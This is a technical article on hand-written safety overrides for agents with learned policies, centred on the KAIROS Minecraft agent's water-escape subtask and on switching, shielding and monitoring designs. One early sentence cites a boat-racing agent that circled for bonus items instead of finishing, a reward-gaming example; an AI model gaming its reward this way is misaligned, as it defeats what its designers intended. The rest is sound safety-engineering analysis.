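# Hard-coded safety overrides in agents that use learned policies

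## The Minecraft agent that left the water

A hard-coded safety override is a hand-written behaviour that takes control of an autonomous agent when a detector signals danger, whatever the agent was doing. Designers mostly add overrides to agents that learn their ordinary behaviour, because an engineer can read and check a short program for one emergency, but nobody can tell from a trained network's weights how it will act in every situation.

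An agent here is a program that repeatedly receives an observation and chooses an action, often many times a second. Its policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the observation. MineRL's *General Information*, part of the documentation for a toolkit that connects such programs to the video game Minecraft, describes an example in which the observation is a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels and the action is a set of key presses (forward, back, left, jump, attack and so on) together with a turn of the camera. A learned policy comes from training on data or reward rather than being written by hand.

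One policy is rarely enough for a long job, so many designers build hierarchical agents, which divide the job into subtasks. Each subtask is a behaviour with its own goal that runs for many time steps, and an arbiter selects which subtask has control at each step. An override subtask takes control from whatever else is running when a monitor fires. The monitor uses sensors or predictions to determine whether the override should act. The fallback behaviour is what the agent does while the override has control, and the hand-back is the return of control to the learned policy afterwards.

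Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Learning from Human Feedback and Knowledge Engineering to Solve Hierarchical Tasks*, describe a Minecraft agent from 2021 with a simple version of this arrangement. A learned policy steers the agent around the landscape, and a hand-written behaviour takes it out of the water whenever an image classifier labels it as swimming.

### The BASALT competition

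The agent was an entry in the MineRL BASALT competition (Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks), held at the 2021 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. Unlike most such contests, BASALT supplied no reward function, a formula that scores what the agent does. Agents sometimes find ways to score well that the designer never intended. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that circled endlessly to collect bonus items and never finished the race. BASALT entrants instead received four tasks in plain English: find a cave and stop inside it (FindCave), build a waterfall and take a picture of it (MakeWaterfall), pen two animals of the same kind beside a village house (CreateVillageAnimalPen), and build a house in the local style without harming the village (BuildVillageHouse).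 They also received 40 to 80 recordings of people attempting each task, including some failed attempts, and could use up to four days of computing and ten hours of further human feedback.

Human judges watched videos of two agents on the same task and chose the one that had done better. The organisers converted thousands of these choices into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that ranks players from the outcomes of matches. Ten teams submitted agents for all four tasks. Team KAIROS came first with an average normalised score of 0.67, against 0.61 and 0.55 for the next two teams, and also won the prize for the most human-like agent. AIcrowd's *Problem Statements* lists its members as Bharat Prakash, David Watkins, Nicholas Waytowich and Vinicius Goecks. Shah and colleagues caution that a second round of judging could plausibly reorder the top three. The victory also came almost wholly from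 MakeWaterfall, on which KAIROS scored 2.81, compared with between −0.23 and 0.15 on the other three tasks. Zero on this scale is the average of all the agents in the comparison.

### How the agent worked

Goecks and colleagues had no reward and little computing time, so they ruled out reinforcement learning, which trains a policy by trial and error. Imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded human behaviour, performed poorly on whole tasks. They attribute this to the small number of demonstrations. They settled on a hybrid, training models for the parts that the data could support and writing the rest by hand.

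The team used imitation learning for movement. For each task, they trained a convolutional neural network, the standard kind of network for images, on the human recordings after masking out every action unrelated to movement. The resulting navigation policy searches the landscape for a cave, a mountainside or a building plot, but it cannot place a block or throw anything.

A second network, the state classifier, labelled what the camera showed. People had gone through 81,888 frames and marked each one for 12 features that the designers considered useful, such as a cave, a wall, animals or open ground, or else marked it "none". A frame could carry several labels, and "none" made up 54.47 per cent of the total. The team used 80 per cent of the frames for training and divided the rest equally between validation and testing. Some labels were very rare (animals inside a finished pen accounted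 for 0.81 per cent), so the training procedure drew the rarer classes more often, in proportion to

$$1 - \frac{N_i}{M},$$

where $N_i$ is the number of labels in class $i$ and $M$ the number in all classes. Goecks and colleagues call this quantity a probability, although over 13 classes it sums to about 12 and only makes sense as a relative weight. It comes to about 0.46 for "none" and 0.96 for the label that marks a large body of water ahead.

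The rules barred entrants from reading the agent's position out of the game, and the team estimated it from the agent's own actions. Minecraft runs at 20 frames a second and a player walks at roughly 4.317 metres a second, which means that each frame of walking adds 0.216 metres in the current direction. The figure is 0.281 metres for sprinting and 0.356 for sprinting and jumping together. The heading $\theta$ is the running total of the horizontal camera turns that the agent has commanded, and the position follows from

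$$\dot{x} = V\cos\theta, \qquad \dot{y} = V\sin\theta,$$

with $V$ the speed. This odometry assumes flat ground, and it drifts whenever the agent is stuck behind an obstacle, because the team found no reliable way to detect that. Attaching the classifier's labels to the estimated positions gave the agent a rough map of where it had come across water, caves and animals.

The arbiter was a state machine, a hand-written program that is always in one of a fixed set of states and switches between them when set conditions are met. It picked one subtask at every time step. In CreateVillageAnimalPen, for example, the navigation policy had control until the classifier detected open ground. A building subtask then replayed the key presses one human player had used to build a pen. Next the agent used its map to walk to the nearest animals it had passed, held out food to lure them, and led them back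 to the pen. It then stepped away and threw a snowball, the agreed signal for taking a picture and ending the episode. In FindCave, the agent only had to navigate until the classifier detected the inside of a cave, then throw the snowball.

### What the paper records about the escape

Goecks and colleagues describe the water escape in one sentence when they explain their method. They write that a human designer also implemented a "safety-critical subtask" that lets the agent get out of a body of water "whenever the state classifier detects that the agent is swimming". The state classifier is therefore the monitor, the state machine is the arbiter and the escape is the fallback behaviour. They mention the subtask once more, in the discussion of results, where they credit it with freeing the agent from bodies of water "and other obstacles around the environment", which is broader than the function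 they first described.

The rest of the paper does not quite support even this short description. None of the 13 labels is "swimming". The nearest is *danger_ahead*, which Goecks and colleagues define as the agent looking at a large body of water; another label, *good_waterfall_view*, marks water in view and belongs to the waterfall task. An appendix lists the sequence of subtasks for each of the four tasks, and none includes the escape. Goecks and colleagues don't say which state the machine enters when the agent falls into a lake, or which state it enters afterwards. Shah and colleagues, who include the four members of KAIROS, also describe the agent without mentioning the escape, and take the snowball throw as their main example of an engineered subtask. The account viniciusguigo published the agent's code in *KAIROS MineRL BASALT*, with a guide that covers installing and running it but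 not how any subtask works.

Perhaps the classifier had another label that the paper omits, or perhaps the state machine treated *danger_ahead* as evidence of swimming, since a swimming agent usually has water in front of it. A swimming detector would act only once the agent was in the water, whereas a trigger on *danger_ahead* would also fire on the beach, making the subtask partly a rule for keeping away from lakes. Goecks and colleagues write that the agent searches for caves "while avoiding water", but that phrase could as easily refer to behavior the navigation policy had learned from human players, who presumably walked around lakes too.

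### The evaluation

In its own evaluation, the team compared the hybrid agent with a purely learned agent, a purely engineered agent and recordings of human players. The learned agent was trained entirely by imitation learning and had no classifier, odometry or state machine. The team describes the engineered agent as almost identical to the hybrid, except that it used random movement and camera commands instead of the navigation policy. The team collected ten videos of each competitor for each task, 160 in all. Seven people then made 268 pairwise judgements. For each judgement, a person watched two videos of the same task and answered which agent had completed it best, which had been fastest and which had behaved more like a human. An answer of "none" counted as a draw.

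| Agent | Movement | Classifier, odometry, state machine, hand-coded subtasks | Water escape | Human-likeness, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | learned, as part of the whole task | no | no | 20.09 ± 2.04 |
| Engineered | random | yes | yes (implied) | 26.02 ± 1.56 |
| Hybrid | learned | yes | yes | 26.94 ± 1.57 |
| Hybrid without the escape | learned | yes | no | no such run |

The ratings are TrueSkill means, with TrueSkill's estimate of the uncertainty after the plus-or-minus sign. Human players reached 36.41. The imitation agent learned all its behavior from human recordings, yet it was rated the least human-like of the three agents, almost seven points behind the hybrid. Goecks and colleagues attribute this to the lack of an override subtask to get the imitation agent out of water and other obstacles.

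The explanation is plausible, since an agent that bobs in a lake until the video ends does not look like a person playing a game. But the experiment cannot establish it, because the imitation agent also lacked several other things and the team never ran the hybrid agent with only the escape removed. The team also did not report how often the escape fired or how many imitation videos ended in the water. Either number would have helped a good deal and taken little work to get, since the team already had the videos.

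The engineered agent moved at random and still scored 5.93 points above the imitation agent, compared with 6.85 points above it for the hybrid. Most of the gap therefore remains when random movement replaces the learned navigation, so the cause is probably something that the hybrid and the engineered agent share. Both have the escape behavior, but both also have building subtasks that replay a real player's recorded actions, which is an obvious way to look human. The hybrid's lead over the imitation agent in human-likeness is largest on BuildVillageHouse (24.61 against 16.04), where the replayed house-building is the main thing to watch.

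### FindCave

FindCave is a cleaner comparison because the agent doesn't have to build anything, and its only engineered parts are the snowball throw and, presumably, the escape from water.

| FindCave | Imitation | Engineered | Hybrid | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best performer | 24.32 ± 1.27 | 24.29 ± 1.21 | 25.14 ± 1.19 | 32.90 ± 1.52 |
| More human-like | 21.53 ± 1.70 | 26.61 ± 1.43 | 28.25 ± 1.51 | 38.95 ± 1.96 |

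The imitation agent and the engineered agent tie on performance, but the engineered agent leads on human-likeness by 5.08 points, about 2.3 times the combined uncertainty of the two ratings if they are treated as independent. Judges thought an agent wandering at random was more human-like than one trained to copy people. Something in the imitation agent's videos must have looked wrong to them, and it cannot have been replayed building actions. This result supports the paper's explanation more than any of its other results do.

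There is at least one other serious explanation for why the imitation agent seemed unlike a person, which is how it ended episodes. The hybrid and engineered agents threw the snowball, which ends the episode, only when the classifier was confident that they were inside a cave. The imitation agent had to learn from the recordings when to throw it, and imitation-trained agents tended to get this wrong. Shah and colleagues report that team Obsidian, which came second with a different imitation method, had to prevent its agent from ending an episode unless its confidence passed a threshold, because it tended to stop too early. An agent that throws its snowball in an open field after a few seconds would also seem unlike a person to a judge, even if water played no part. The imitation agent could also press every key, while the hybrid's navigation policy could only move, so stray actions with tools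 and items are another possible explanation.

Each comparison also had few judgements. Four competitors make six pairings per task, so 268 judgements spread evenly over four tasks would give about 11 per pairing. Goecks and colleagues report that on FindCave, judges preferred the engineered agent's performance to the imitation agent's 33.3 per cent of the time, the imitation agent's 22.2 per cent of the time, and neither in the rest. Those percentages are consistent with nine judgements, with three for the engineered agent, two for the imitation agent and four for neither. The human-likeness ratings also use each agent's matches against the other competitors, so they are based on more than nine comparisons, but not many more.

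The competition collected many more judgements than the team did, and these give a check on performance, but it published no human-likeness scores to compare with the team's. On FindCave the KAIROS agent scored −0.23 and the organisers' imitation baseline scored −0.26, a negligible difference when the uncertainty of an individual rating was typically around 0.7 before normalisation. The escape did not visibly help the agent find caves, whatever its effect on how human the agent looked. This is not very surprising, since an agent that has climbed out of a lake still has to search for a cave.

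Obsidian scored 1.07 on the same task, the best result of any team, without a hand-written escape. Its policy included a recurrent network, which carries information from one time step to the next. Shah and colleagues write that this allowed the agent to learn to swim, which requires holding the same action for many steps. They contrast it with similarly trained policies that lacked recurrence. The KAIROS navigation policy was a plain convolutional network. The KAIROS team may have needed a water override partly because this type of policy is bad at sustained actions, and a policy with memory might have made the override less necessary. The two agents differed in too many ways for their scores to confirm this, but the comparison suggests that an override's value depends on the policy it is used with. There was no ablation on the KAIROS agent, and one would have measured the override's value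 for that policy only.

Goecks and colleagues call the escape safety-critical, but the judges rated agents on completion, speed and resemblance to a person, none of which measures safety. A count of drownings, or a comparison of time in the water with and without the subtask, would have measured safety more directly.

### Questions the example raises

A monitor that waits for swimming fires only after the agent has entered the state the designer wanted to avoid. This is acceptable in Minecraft, where a player can usually climb out. It would be useless in *GTAGym* (2026), a set of tasks in a commercial action game, where a car driven into deep water sinks irreversibly and cannot reach its destination. An earlier trigger such as *danger_ahead* could interrupt MakeWaterfall, in which the agent is supposed to pour out water and then stand looking at it. A monitor that cannot tell a lake from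 a waterfall would stop the task at its last step.

Goecks and colleagues write that a designer hard-coded each engineered subtask as a sequence of actions. If the escape from water was a fixed sequence, such as holding the jump and forward keys, it would work when the shore lay ahead but carry the agent further out when the shore lay behind. For a better escape, the agent would need to know where land is. It had a map that might have helped, but its odometry had speeds for walking, sprinting and jumping but not for swimming, so the estimated position would probably have drifted while the agent was in the water.

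Returning control after the override creates problems that the published subtask sequences don't address. The navigation policy led the agent into the lake, so if it resumes at the water's edge with a similar image as input, it may well steer the agent back in. The agent could then alternate between entering and leaving until time runs out. Interrupting a building subtask would be worse, because that subtask replays recorded key presses and depends on the agent being in the expected position. After even a short swim, the agent would put the remaining blocks in the wrong places.

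The override had little chance to affect what this agent learned, because the team trained the navigation policy on human recordings before the override ever acted. If a policy keeps training while an override protects it, its experience includes rescues it did not perform and may never include what would have happened without them.

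## How an override takes control from a learned policy

Goecks and colleagues do not specify how the water escape displaces the subtask that is already running. Robotics, game programming and aviation each have standard methods for this. All of these methods can hand over control within a time step or so, and they differ mostly in what they do to the behaviour they override.

### What makes a subtask an override

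The arbiter's rule for each time step defines an override subtask exactly. Let $m_t$ be 1 when the monitor fires at time step $t$, and let $r_t$ be 1 when the condition for the hand-back holds. The arbiter stores one extra bit, $z_t$, which is 1 while the override has control:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } m_t = 1 \\ 0 & \text{if } m_t = 0 \text{ and } r_t = 1 \\ z_{t-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad a_t = \begin{cases} \pi_F(o_t) & \text{if } z_t = 1 \\ \pi_L(o_t) & \text{if } z_t = 0 \end{cases}$$

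Here $a_t$ is the action, $o_t$ the observation, $\pi_F$ the fallback behaviour and $\pi_L$ whatever the agent would otherwise do. Without the stored bit, the agent would stop escaping as soon as the classifier missed a single frame. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) call a switch with such a memory latched in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*. An unlatched switch returns control as soon as the alarm clears.

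Several other safety methods resemble an override but work differently. A safety filter checks each proposed action and changes only the unsafe ones. At the edge of a lake, it might change "forward" to "stand still" for one step, after which the policy chooses again. An action mask removes unsafe actions from the available options before the policy chooses. A training penalty subtracts reward whenever the agent enters the water. This may teach the policy to avoid water, but it adds no mechanism to stop the trained agent if the policy still chooses to enter.

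A plain stop cuts off the agent's actions, usually until a person steps in. In Minecraft, that is fine on grass, but a player who presses nothing in deep water sinks. An override subtask keeps acting until the agent reaches dry land, then lets the agent continue.

### A transition from every state

In a state machine, the override is one more state, and the designer makes it reachable from all the others. Drawing each transition separately invites mistakes. Goecks and colleagues list 16 steps across their four tasks, so a separate design would need 16 transitions to the escape, and forgetting one would leave a step during which the agent ignores water. It is safer to test for danger once, before the program considers anything else. For the animal-pen task, the program might look like this:

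```
state = SEARCH
at every time step:
    if swimming() and state is not ESCAPE:
        saved = state
        state = ESCAPE
    else if state is ESCAPE and on_land():
        state = saved
    else:
        apply the ordinary transitions
        (SEARCH to BUILD, BUILD to FETCH_ANIMALS, ...)
    press the keys for the current state
```

Suppose the agent is building its pen beside a lake and falls in after playing 200 of the 400 frames in the recording of a human builder. The alarm changes the state from BUILD to ESCAPE at the next time step. What goes wrong after the agent climbs out depends on what the variable `saved` contains. If it holds only the name BUILD, the agent replays the recording from the first frame and begins a second pen wherever it climbed out. If it also holds the frame number, the agent builds the second half of a pen some distance from the first half. A designer could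 instead send the agent back to SEARCH, which would at least make it look for open ground again, though with fewer fences in its inventory than it started with.

### Subsumption

*A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes an older design, a robot controller built from layers with no central program that selects a state. Brooks called this a subsumption architecture. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it head for distant places. Each layer consists of modules, small state machines that send messages along wires. One module can inhibit another, which blocks the other's outgoing messages for a set time, or suppress it, which blocks the other's incoming messages and substitutes different ones.

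Obstacle avoidance is the lowest layer in Brooks's robot, and higher layers can suppress it. A level 0 module called Runaway turns the robot away from nearby objects, but a level 1 module called Avoid replaces Runaway's commands with its own. The robot still dodges obstacles because Avoid does a similar calculation, treating each sonar reading as a push and adding the pushes to the robot's intended heading. Another level 0 module, Collide, sends a halt signal whenever something is directly ahead, and Brooks describes no wire that suppresses it. The halt is therefore the part of his design that has real priority, although it only stops the robot and doesn't pursue a goal. He reports several hours of operation without a collision, but adds that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow.

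A learned policy added as the top layer of this robot could suppress an escape from water. To make the escape an override, the designer would have to reverse the connection so that the escape suppressed the policy's key presses. A suppressed module keeps running, so if the alarm came halfway through building the pen, the recording would keep playing while the agent swam, and those key presses would be lost. When the agent returned to land, a section of fence would be missing and the rest of the recording would play in the wrong place.

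### Interrupting an option

In reinforcement learning, the usual mathematical model of a subtask is the option, which Richard Sutton, Doina Precup and Satinder Singh set out in 1999. An option consists of the states in which it may start, a policy to follow, and a rule that gives the probability of ending in each state. Normally the agent follows an option until this rule ends it. Sutton, Precup and Singh also considered agents that can break off early. At each step, such an agent compares the value of continuing with its current option $o$ in state $s$, written $Q(s,o)$, with the value $V(s)$ of choosing an option afresh, and it interrupts when

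$$Q(s,o) < V(s).$$

Value here means the total reward the agent can expect from then on. Interruption of this kind provably never lowers the expected reward, as long as the values are accurate.

A hard-coded override takes control whenever its trigger condition is met, without comparing the values of the available actions. This matters most when the task is nearly complete. An agent with one fence left to place might correctly estimate that finishing the pen is worth a few seconds in shallow water. But if it drowned too rarely in training to learn how bad drowning is, it might finish the pen while its air runs out. The override prevents the agent from staying to finish the pen in either case, even though staying is sensible in the first.

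The KAIROS agent could not have used value-based interruption, because the competition gave it no reward from which to estimate values. In the options formalism, an option may start only in certain states. A building routine that expects open ground, for example, should not start on a plot with a half-built pen. The agent's published design leaves open whether it checks for this.

### The first branch of a behaviour tree

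Game developers invented behaviour trees as a more modular alternative to large state machines. The root of the tree sends out a signal called a tick many times a second, and a behaviour runs only while it receives ticks. Every node that receives one returns Running, Success or Failure to the node above it. Two kinds of node do most of the routing. A Sequence ticks its children from left to right and goes on to the next only if the current one returns Success. A Fallback also works from left to right, but goes on only if the current child returns Failure. (The name has nothing to do with fallback behaviours in particular.)

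Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, use these nodes to place a learned controller beneath a safety check. Their tree is a Sequence with three children. The leftmost tests whether the agent is safe and runs an emergency behaviour if it is not. The middle one tests whether the learned controller is still within its allotted time and, if it is not, runs a conventional controller that is known to reach the goal. This second override guards against a policy that is harmless but never finishes. The learned controller is on the right and receives a tick only when both tests succeed. They also prove conditions under which the whole tree stays safe and reaches its goal.

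For the pen task, a tree in this style would be:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        condition: not swimming
        action: get out of the water
    Fallback
        condition: pen is complete
        action: build the pen
    Fallback
        condition: two animals are in the pen
        action: fetch the animals
    action: throw the snowball
```

On dry land the first condition returns Success, so the ticks pass on to the building work. When the agent falls into the water, the condition returns Failure and the ticks go to the escape, which returns Running. The Sequence stops there, so "build the pen" receives no tick. The tree doesn't have to cancel the building or save its state. When the agent is back on land, the ticks reach the second branch again, the test for a complete pen fails, and building resumes.

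Whether the agent resumes sensibly depends on how "build the pen" is implemented. If it is a recording, it will restart or continue in the wrong place, as it would in the state machine. The tree does better only if the designer splits the work into parts that the agent can check, such as "the north side is closed", so that the agent finds and repairs the gap. The KAIROS classifier could not have supported these checks, because its nearest label, *good_pen_view*, marks a pen with animals already in it.

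The safety branch also has to run on every tick. Many behaviour-tree libraries offer a Sequence with memory, which skips children that have already succeeded. It is useful for a list of chores, but if it were at the top of this tree, the agent would check for water once, on dry land, and not again until the whole task ended.

### The Simplex switch

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in 2001, moves the override outside the task program. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simple controller that engineers trust, and decision logic that chooses which one controls the machine. The trusted controller keeps calculating its command even when the machine isn't using it. The logic often uses a function $h(x)$ of the machine's state $x$ that is positive wherever the trusted controller can still keep the machine safe. It switches to the trusted controller when $h(x)$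 falls below a small margin $\varepsilon$.

This arrangement works for almost any main controller, including a neural network or a human pilot, because the switch does not depend on how that controller works. Engineers can replace the network without verifying the safety components again. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) extends this separation to the operating system, using two virtual machines on a single chip. One runs the neural network under Linux. The other contains the monitor, the safe controller and the connections to sensors and motors, typically under an operating system built for strict timing. The switch can then also protect against late output from the network or an attacker who has taken over the Linux side. The Minecraft agent had much less protection. One classifier both selected the subtasks and raised the alarm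 about water, so a single wrong label could both mislead the task program and keep the override from triggering.

Separation causes a problem when the main controller is in the middle of a task. Nesti and colleagues write that their monitor disconnects the neural controller and uses the safe controller's output instead. This is enough for a pendulum or a rover, because the network can start afresh from the latest sensor readings. A program replaying a recording would keep sending key presses that no longer reach the game, with the same result as under subsumption. The designer can prevent this with a signal that pauses the builder, but the switch then works only with controllers that respond to that signal.

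An override need not have absolute priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), a Simplex design that takes over from the pilot to avoid hitting the ground. Under its requirements, it must not act during a landing or aerial refuelling, or when the aircraft is flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues call these conditions interlocks. The pilot can also interrupt a recovery or turn the system off.

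### Shields

Safety filters and action masks are a different approach, because they leave the learned policy in charge and restrict it one action at a time. A shield is a filter or mask that a program derives from a model of the environment. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a toolkit that calculates the risk of every action in every state before training begins:

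$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; p_{\min}(s').$$

The first factor, $P(s' \mid s,a)$, is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to state $s'$. The second, $p_{\min}(s')$, is the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from $s'$ under the safest possible policy. Designers can also count only unsafe states reached within a fixed number of steps. The risk of an action is therefore the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible.

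With a threshold $\delta$, a pre-shield gives the policy a reduced list of actions,

$$\sigma_{\text{pre}}(s) = \{a : \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta\},$$

which makes it an action mask. If no action qualifies, the list contains only the least risky ones. A post-shield lets the policy choose freely and then replaces an unsafe choice:

$$\sigma_{\text{post}}(s,a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } \text{risk}(s,a) \le \delta \\ f(s,a) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

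The designer picks the replacement rule $f$, which can select a fixed action (such as braking), the safest action available, or the safe action to which the policy assigns the highest value.

In one of Pranger and Könighofer's test environments, an agent has to cross a grid of tiles to reach a goal without touching lava. On slippery tiles, the agent has a 0.1 probability of sliding north or south, depending on the tile's tilt. It earns 1 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for slipping into the lava. Pranger and Könighofer trained agents with shield thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, and without a shield, five times each. The shielded agents scored well early in training and seldom touched lava. The unshielded agents also reached a reasonable score, but they kept slipping into the lava throughout training, despite the penalty.

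An escape that starts on contact with lava would come too late here, and one that starts whenever lava is near would also block safe routes. Because the toolkit generates an exact model of the grid, including slip probabilities, the shield can distinguish a dry tile beside the lava from a slippery one that tilts towards it. Nobody has such a model of Minecraft as seen through 64 by 64 pixels, and the toolkit currently handles only small state spaces.

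A lake is harder for a shield to handle than lava, even with a good model, because drowning is slower. The toolkit's sample code looks 15 steps ahead, which would be three quarters of a second in Minecraft. A submerged player has about 15 seconds of air, so for most of that time the shield would rate every key press as equally safe and would not steer the agent toward the shore. An escape behaviour does not need to predict that the agent will drown.

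The threshold applies to each action separately and assumes that the agent is as careful as possible afterwards, so the total risk over several actions can exceed it. A policy that accepts a 1 per cent risk 20 times in a row has an 18 per cent chance of ending up in the lava.

### Barrier-based filters

A list of permitted actions suits a grid but not a car, whose steering and acceleration vary continuously. The corresponding device is a filter that makes the smallest change that keeps the machine safe. Hobbs and colleagues give its standard form, in which $u_{\text{des}}$ is the command from the main controller and $u_{\text{act}}$ the command that reaches the machine:

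$$u_{\text{act}} = \arg\min_{u \in U} \lVert u - u_{\text{des}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_i(x)\,u + b_i(x) \ge 0 \text{ for every } i.$$

$U$ is the set of commands the machine can carry out. Each constraint usually comes from a barrier function $h(x)$ that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter lets $h$ fall no faster than a rate proportional to its current value, $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$. This hardly restricts the controller far from the edge, but at the edge it prevents $h$ from falling at all.

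Take a car heading for a wall, in units where its strongest acceleration is 1 and its hardest braking is −1. At distance $d$ and speed $v$ it needs $v^2/2$ to stop, so $h = 2d - v^2$ is a suitable barrier. Working out $\dot h$ turns the condition into a limit on acceleration:

$$u \le -1 + \frac{\alpha h}{2v}.$$

Suppose that a learned driver demands full acceleration at a speed of 2, and that $\alpha$ is 0.5.

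| Distance to wall | $h$ | Command after the barrier filter | Command after a Simplex switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The filter slows the car early and gently, while the switch brakes hard at the last moment. Passengers would prefer the filter, but it interferes sooner and requires equations for how the car responds to each command. It also works poorly for the Minecraft agent, because a key is either down or up, so the filter can't slightly reduce a "forward" command. Some machines need both kinds of protection. Hobbs and colleagues describe an unmanned aircraft with a monitor and a backup at each of four levels, from keeping the aircraft stable to assigning its missions.

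### When two overrides conflict

If an agent is swimming and an enemy stands on the nearest shore, one override should take the agent out of the water and another should keep it away from enemies. An agent with both overrides needs a rule for when both trigger. The KAIROS agent could not have recognised this situation, since none of its 13 labels marks an enemy.

With a fixed priority, the designer ranks the overrides once, through the order of the tests in a state machine or the branches in a tree. For example, an agent may be in a lake with an enemy on the shore. If the water override ranks first, the agent climbs out beside the enemy. The enemy override then takes over, and the agent may flee back into the lake and repeat the cycle. If the enemy override ranks first, the agent stays in the water for as long as the enemy stays on the shore. A fixed order is easy to read and test, but either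 order is wrong in some situations.

Under severity ranking, the system chooses which danger to handle first when the alarm occurs. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular aircraft system, the Expandable Variable Autonomy Architecture, that deals with the most critical danger first and then the next, as a human pilot would. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground and also to leave its permitted airspace, it avoids the ground even if that means crossing the boundary. That is clearly the right order for those two dangers, but drowning and enemy attacks are harder to compare. The agent would need a common scale for seconds of air and expected injuries, and if the two scores were close, small errors could reverse the ranking every few frames and make the agent swim back and forth. The system also handles only one danger at a time, so its response to the worse one can aggravate the other.

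Adding the two responses together can leave an agent stuck, as happened to Brooks's robot. When a sonar error placed its goal behind a wall, the pull towards the goal and the push away from the wall nearly cancelled out, and the robot stood still. It recovered only because another module detected that it was idle and started a search for a new route. An agent that added "towards the shore" to "away from the enemy" could get stuck in the water in the same way.

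Joint planning looks for one course of action that deals with both dangers. The Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System, which protects against collisions with the ground and with other aircraft, evaluates several manoeuvres for avoiding another aircraft and discards any that would fly into the ground. Similarly, the Minecraft agent in the lake could swim to a different shore, which neither override would make it do alone. Hobbs and colleagues write that such integration greatly increases cost and development time. It also requires more information. The Minecraft agent would need to know where the other shores were and whether its air would last, and an error about either could make the longer swim the worse choice.

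An agent may face two dangers that no single action avoids, as when a car must brake for a wall but a truck is close behind. A barrier filter has one constraint for each danger, and two constraints that are easy to satisfy separately can be impossible to satisfy together. The optimisation then has no solution, so the designer must have decided beforehand which constraint takes priority. The feasibility condition that Hobbs and colleagues give would not reveal this conflict, because it tests each constraint separately.

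## What the monitor detects and how it errs

Even an override with absolute priority does nothing until its monitor fires. A state monitor fires when the agent has already entered a bad state, such as swimming. A predictive monitor fires when it estimates that a bad state is near. A novelty monitor fires when the policy's inputs are unlike its training data, even if nothing dangerous is happening.

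### State, predictive and novelty monitors

A state monitor can prevent harm that builds up after the agent enters the bad state. Drowning in Minecraft is slow enough that an alarm half a second after the fall usually leaves time to swim ashore. The monitor can't prevent harm that is done as soon as the agent enters the state, such as a collision. Its main advantage is that it is easy to test. Each frame shows whether the agent is swimming, so a person can label a few thousand frames and count the classifier's mistakes.

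A predictive monitor can prevent a collision if it fires early enough for the fallback behaviour to work. Nesti and colleagues describe several ways to build one. For a Furuta pendulum, a pole balanced on a rotating arm, they use the equations of motion to estimate the region from which the backup controller can restore balance, as in the Simplex switch. For a rover, whose surroundings are too varied to model with equations, they use a safety envelope, a set of fixed limits on quantities such as speed and distance from obstacles. Reachability analysis is more thorough because it estimates every state the machine could reach from its current one, but they warn that it can need more memory and processing than a real-time system has.

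The monitor raises no alarm for a danger that is missing from the model or the limits. False alarms are harder to count than with a state monitor. If the override pulls the agent back from the edge of a lake, nobody can tell whether the policy would have turned away on its own. To find out, engineers have to run the monitor with the override disconnected and record how often the agent stays out of the water after an alarm.

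Some failures are hard for either of these monitors to catch. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) describes simulations of an aircraft taxiing along a runway while a neural network estimated its position from camera images. All the network's training images came from clear mornings. In each of 20 runs, rain began after 20 seconds, the estimates immediately became much worse, and the aircraft ran off the runway. A predictive monitor that relied on the same estimates would have calculated the distance to the runway's edge from a wrong position. A novelty monitor can fire when the images change, while the aircraft is still near the centre line.

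A novelty monitor misses mistakes that a policy makes in familiar surroundings. The people who recorded the BASALT demonstrations presumably passed many lakes, so a lake is ordinary input to the KAIROS policy, even when the policy steers the agent into it. The monitor may also fire on harmless changes, such as an unusual sunset that the policy handles well. Sinha and colleagues therefore define a fault by the size of the network's error and treat the novelty score only as an indication that the error may be large.

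### How many alarms are false

Suppose that the Minecraft agent spends 2 per cent of its frames in water, and that its classifier detects 95 per cent of those frames and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the dry ones. (These rates are invented for illustration.) At 20 frames a second, a minute contains 1,200 frames, of which 24 are wet and 1,176 dry. The monitor fires on about 22.8 of the wet frames and 11.8 of the dry ones. The false share of its firings is

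$$P(\text{dry} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.98}{0.01 \times 0.98 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.34.$$

About a third of the monitor's firings are false, even though the classifier mislabels only one dry frame in a hundred, because there are 49 dry frames for every wet one. This amounts to nearly 12 false firings a minute. If the agent spent only 0.2 per cent of its time in water, 84 per cent of the firings would be false.

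Emergencies on the road are much rarer than that. If a car has one two-second emergency in 1,000 hours of driving, a monitor with the same error rates and frame rate would fire correctly on 38 frames and falsely on 720,000. A usable monitor for a car needs a far lower false-alarm rate, and designers will be tempted to achieve it by making the monitor slower or less sensitive. The harm from false alarms depends on the fallback behaviour and the task.

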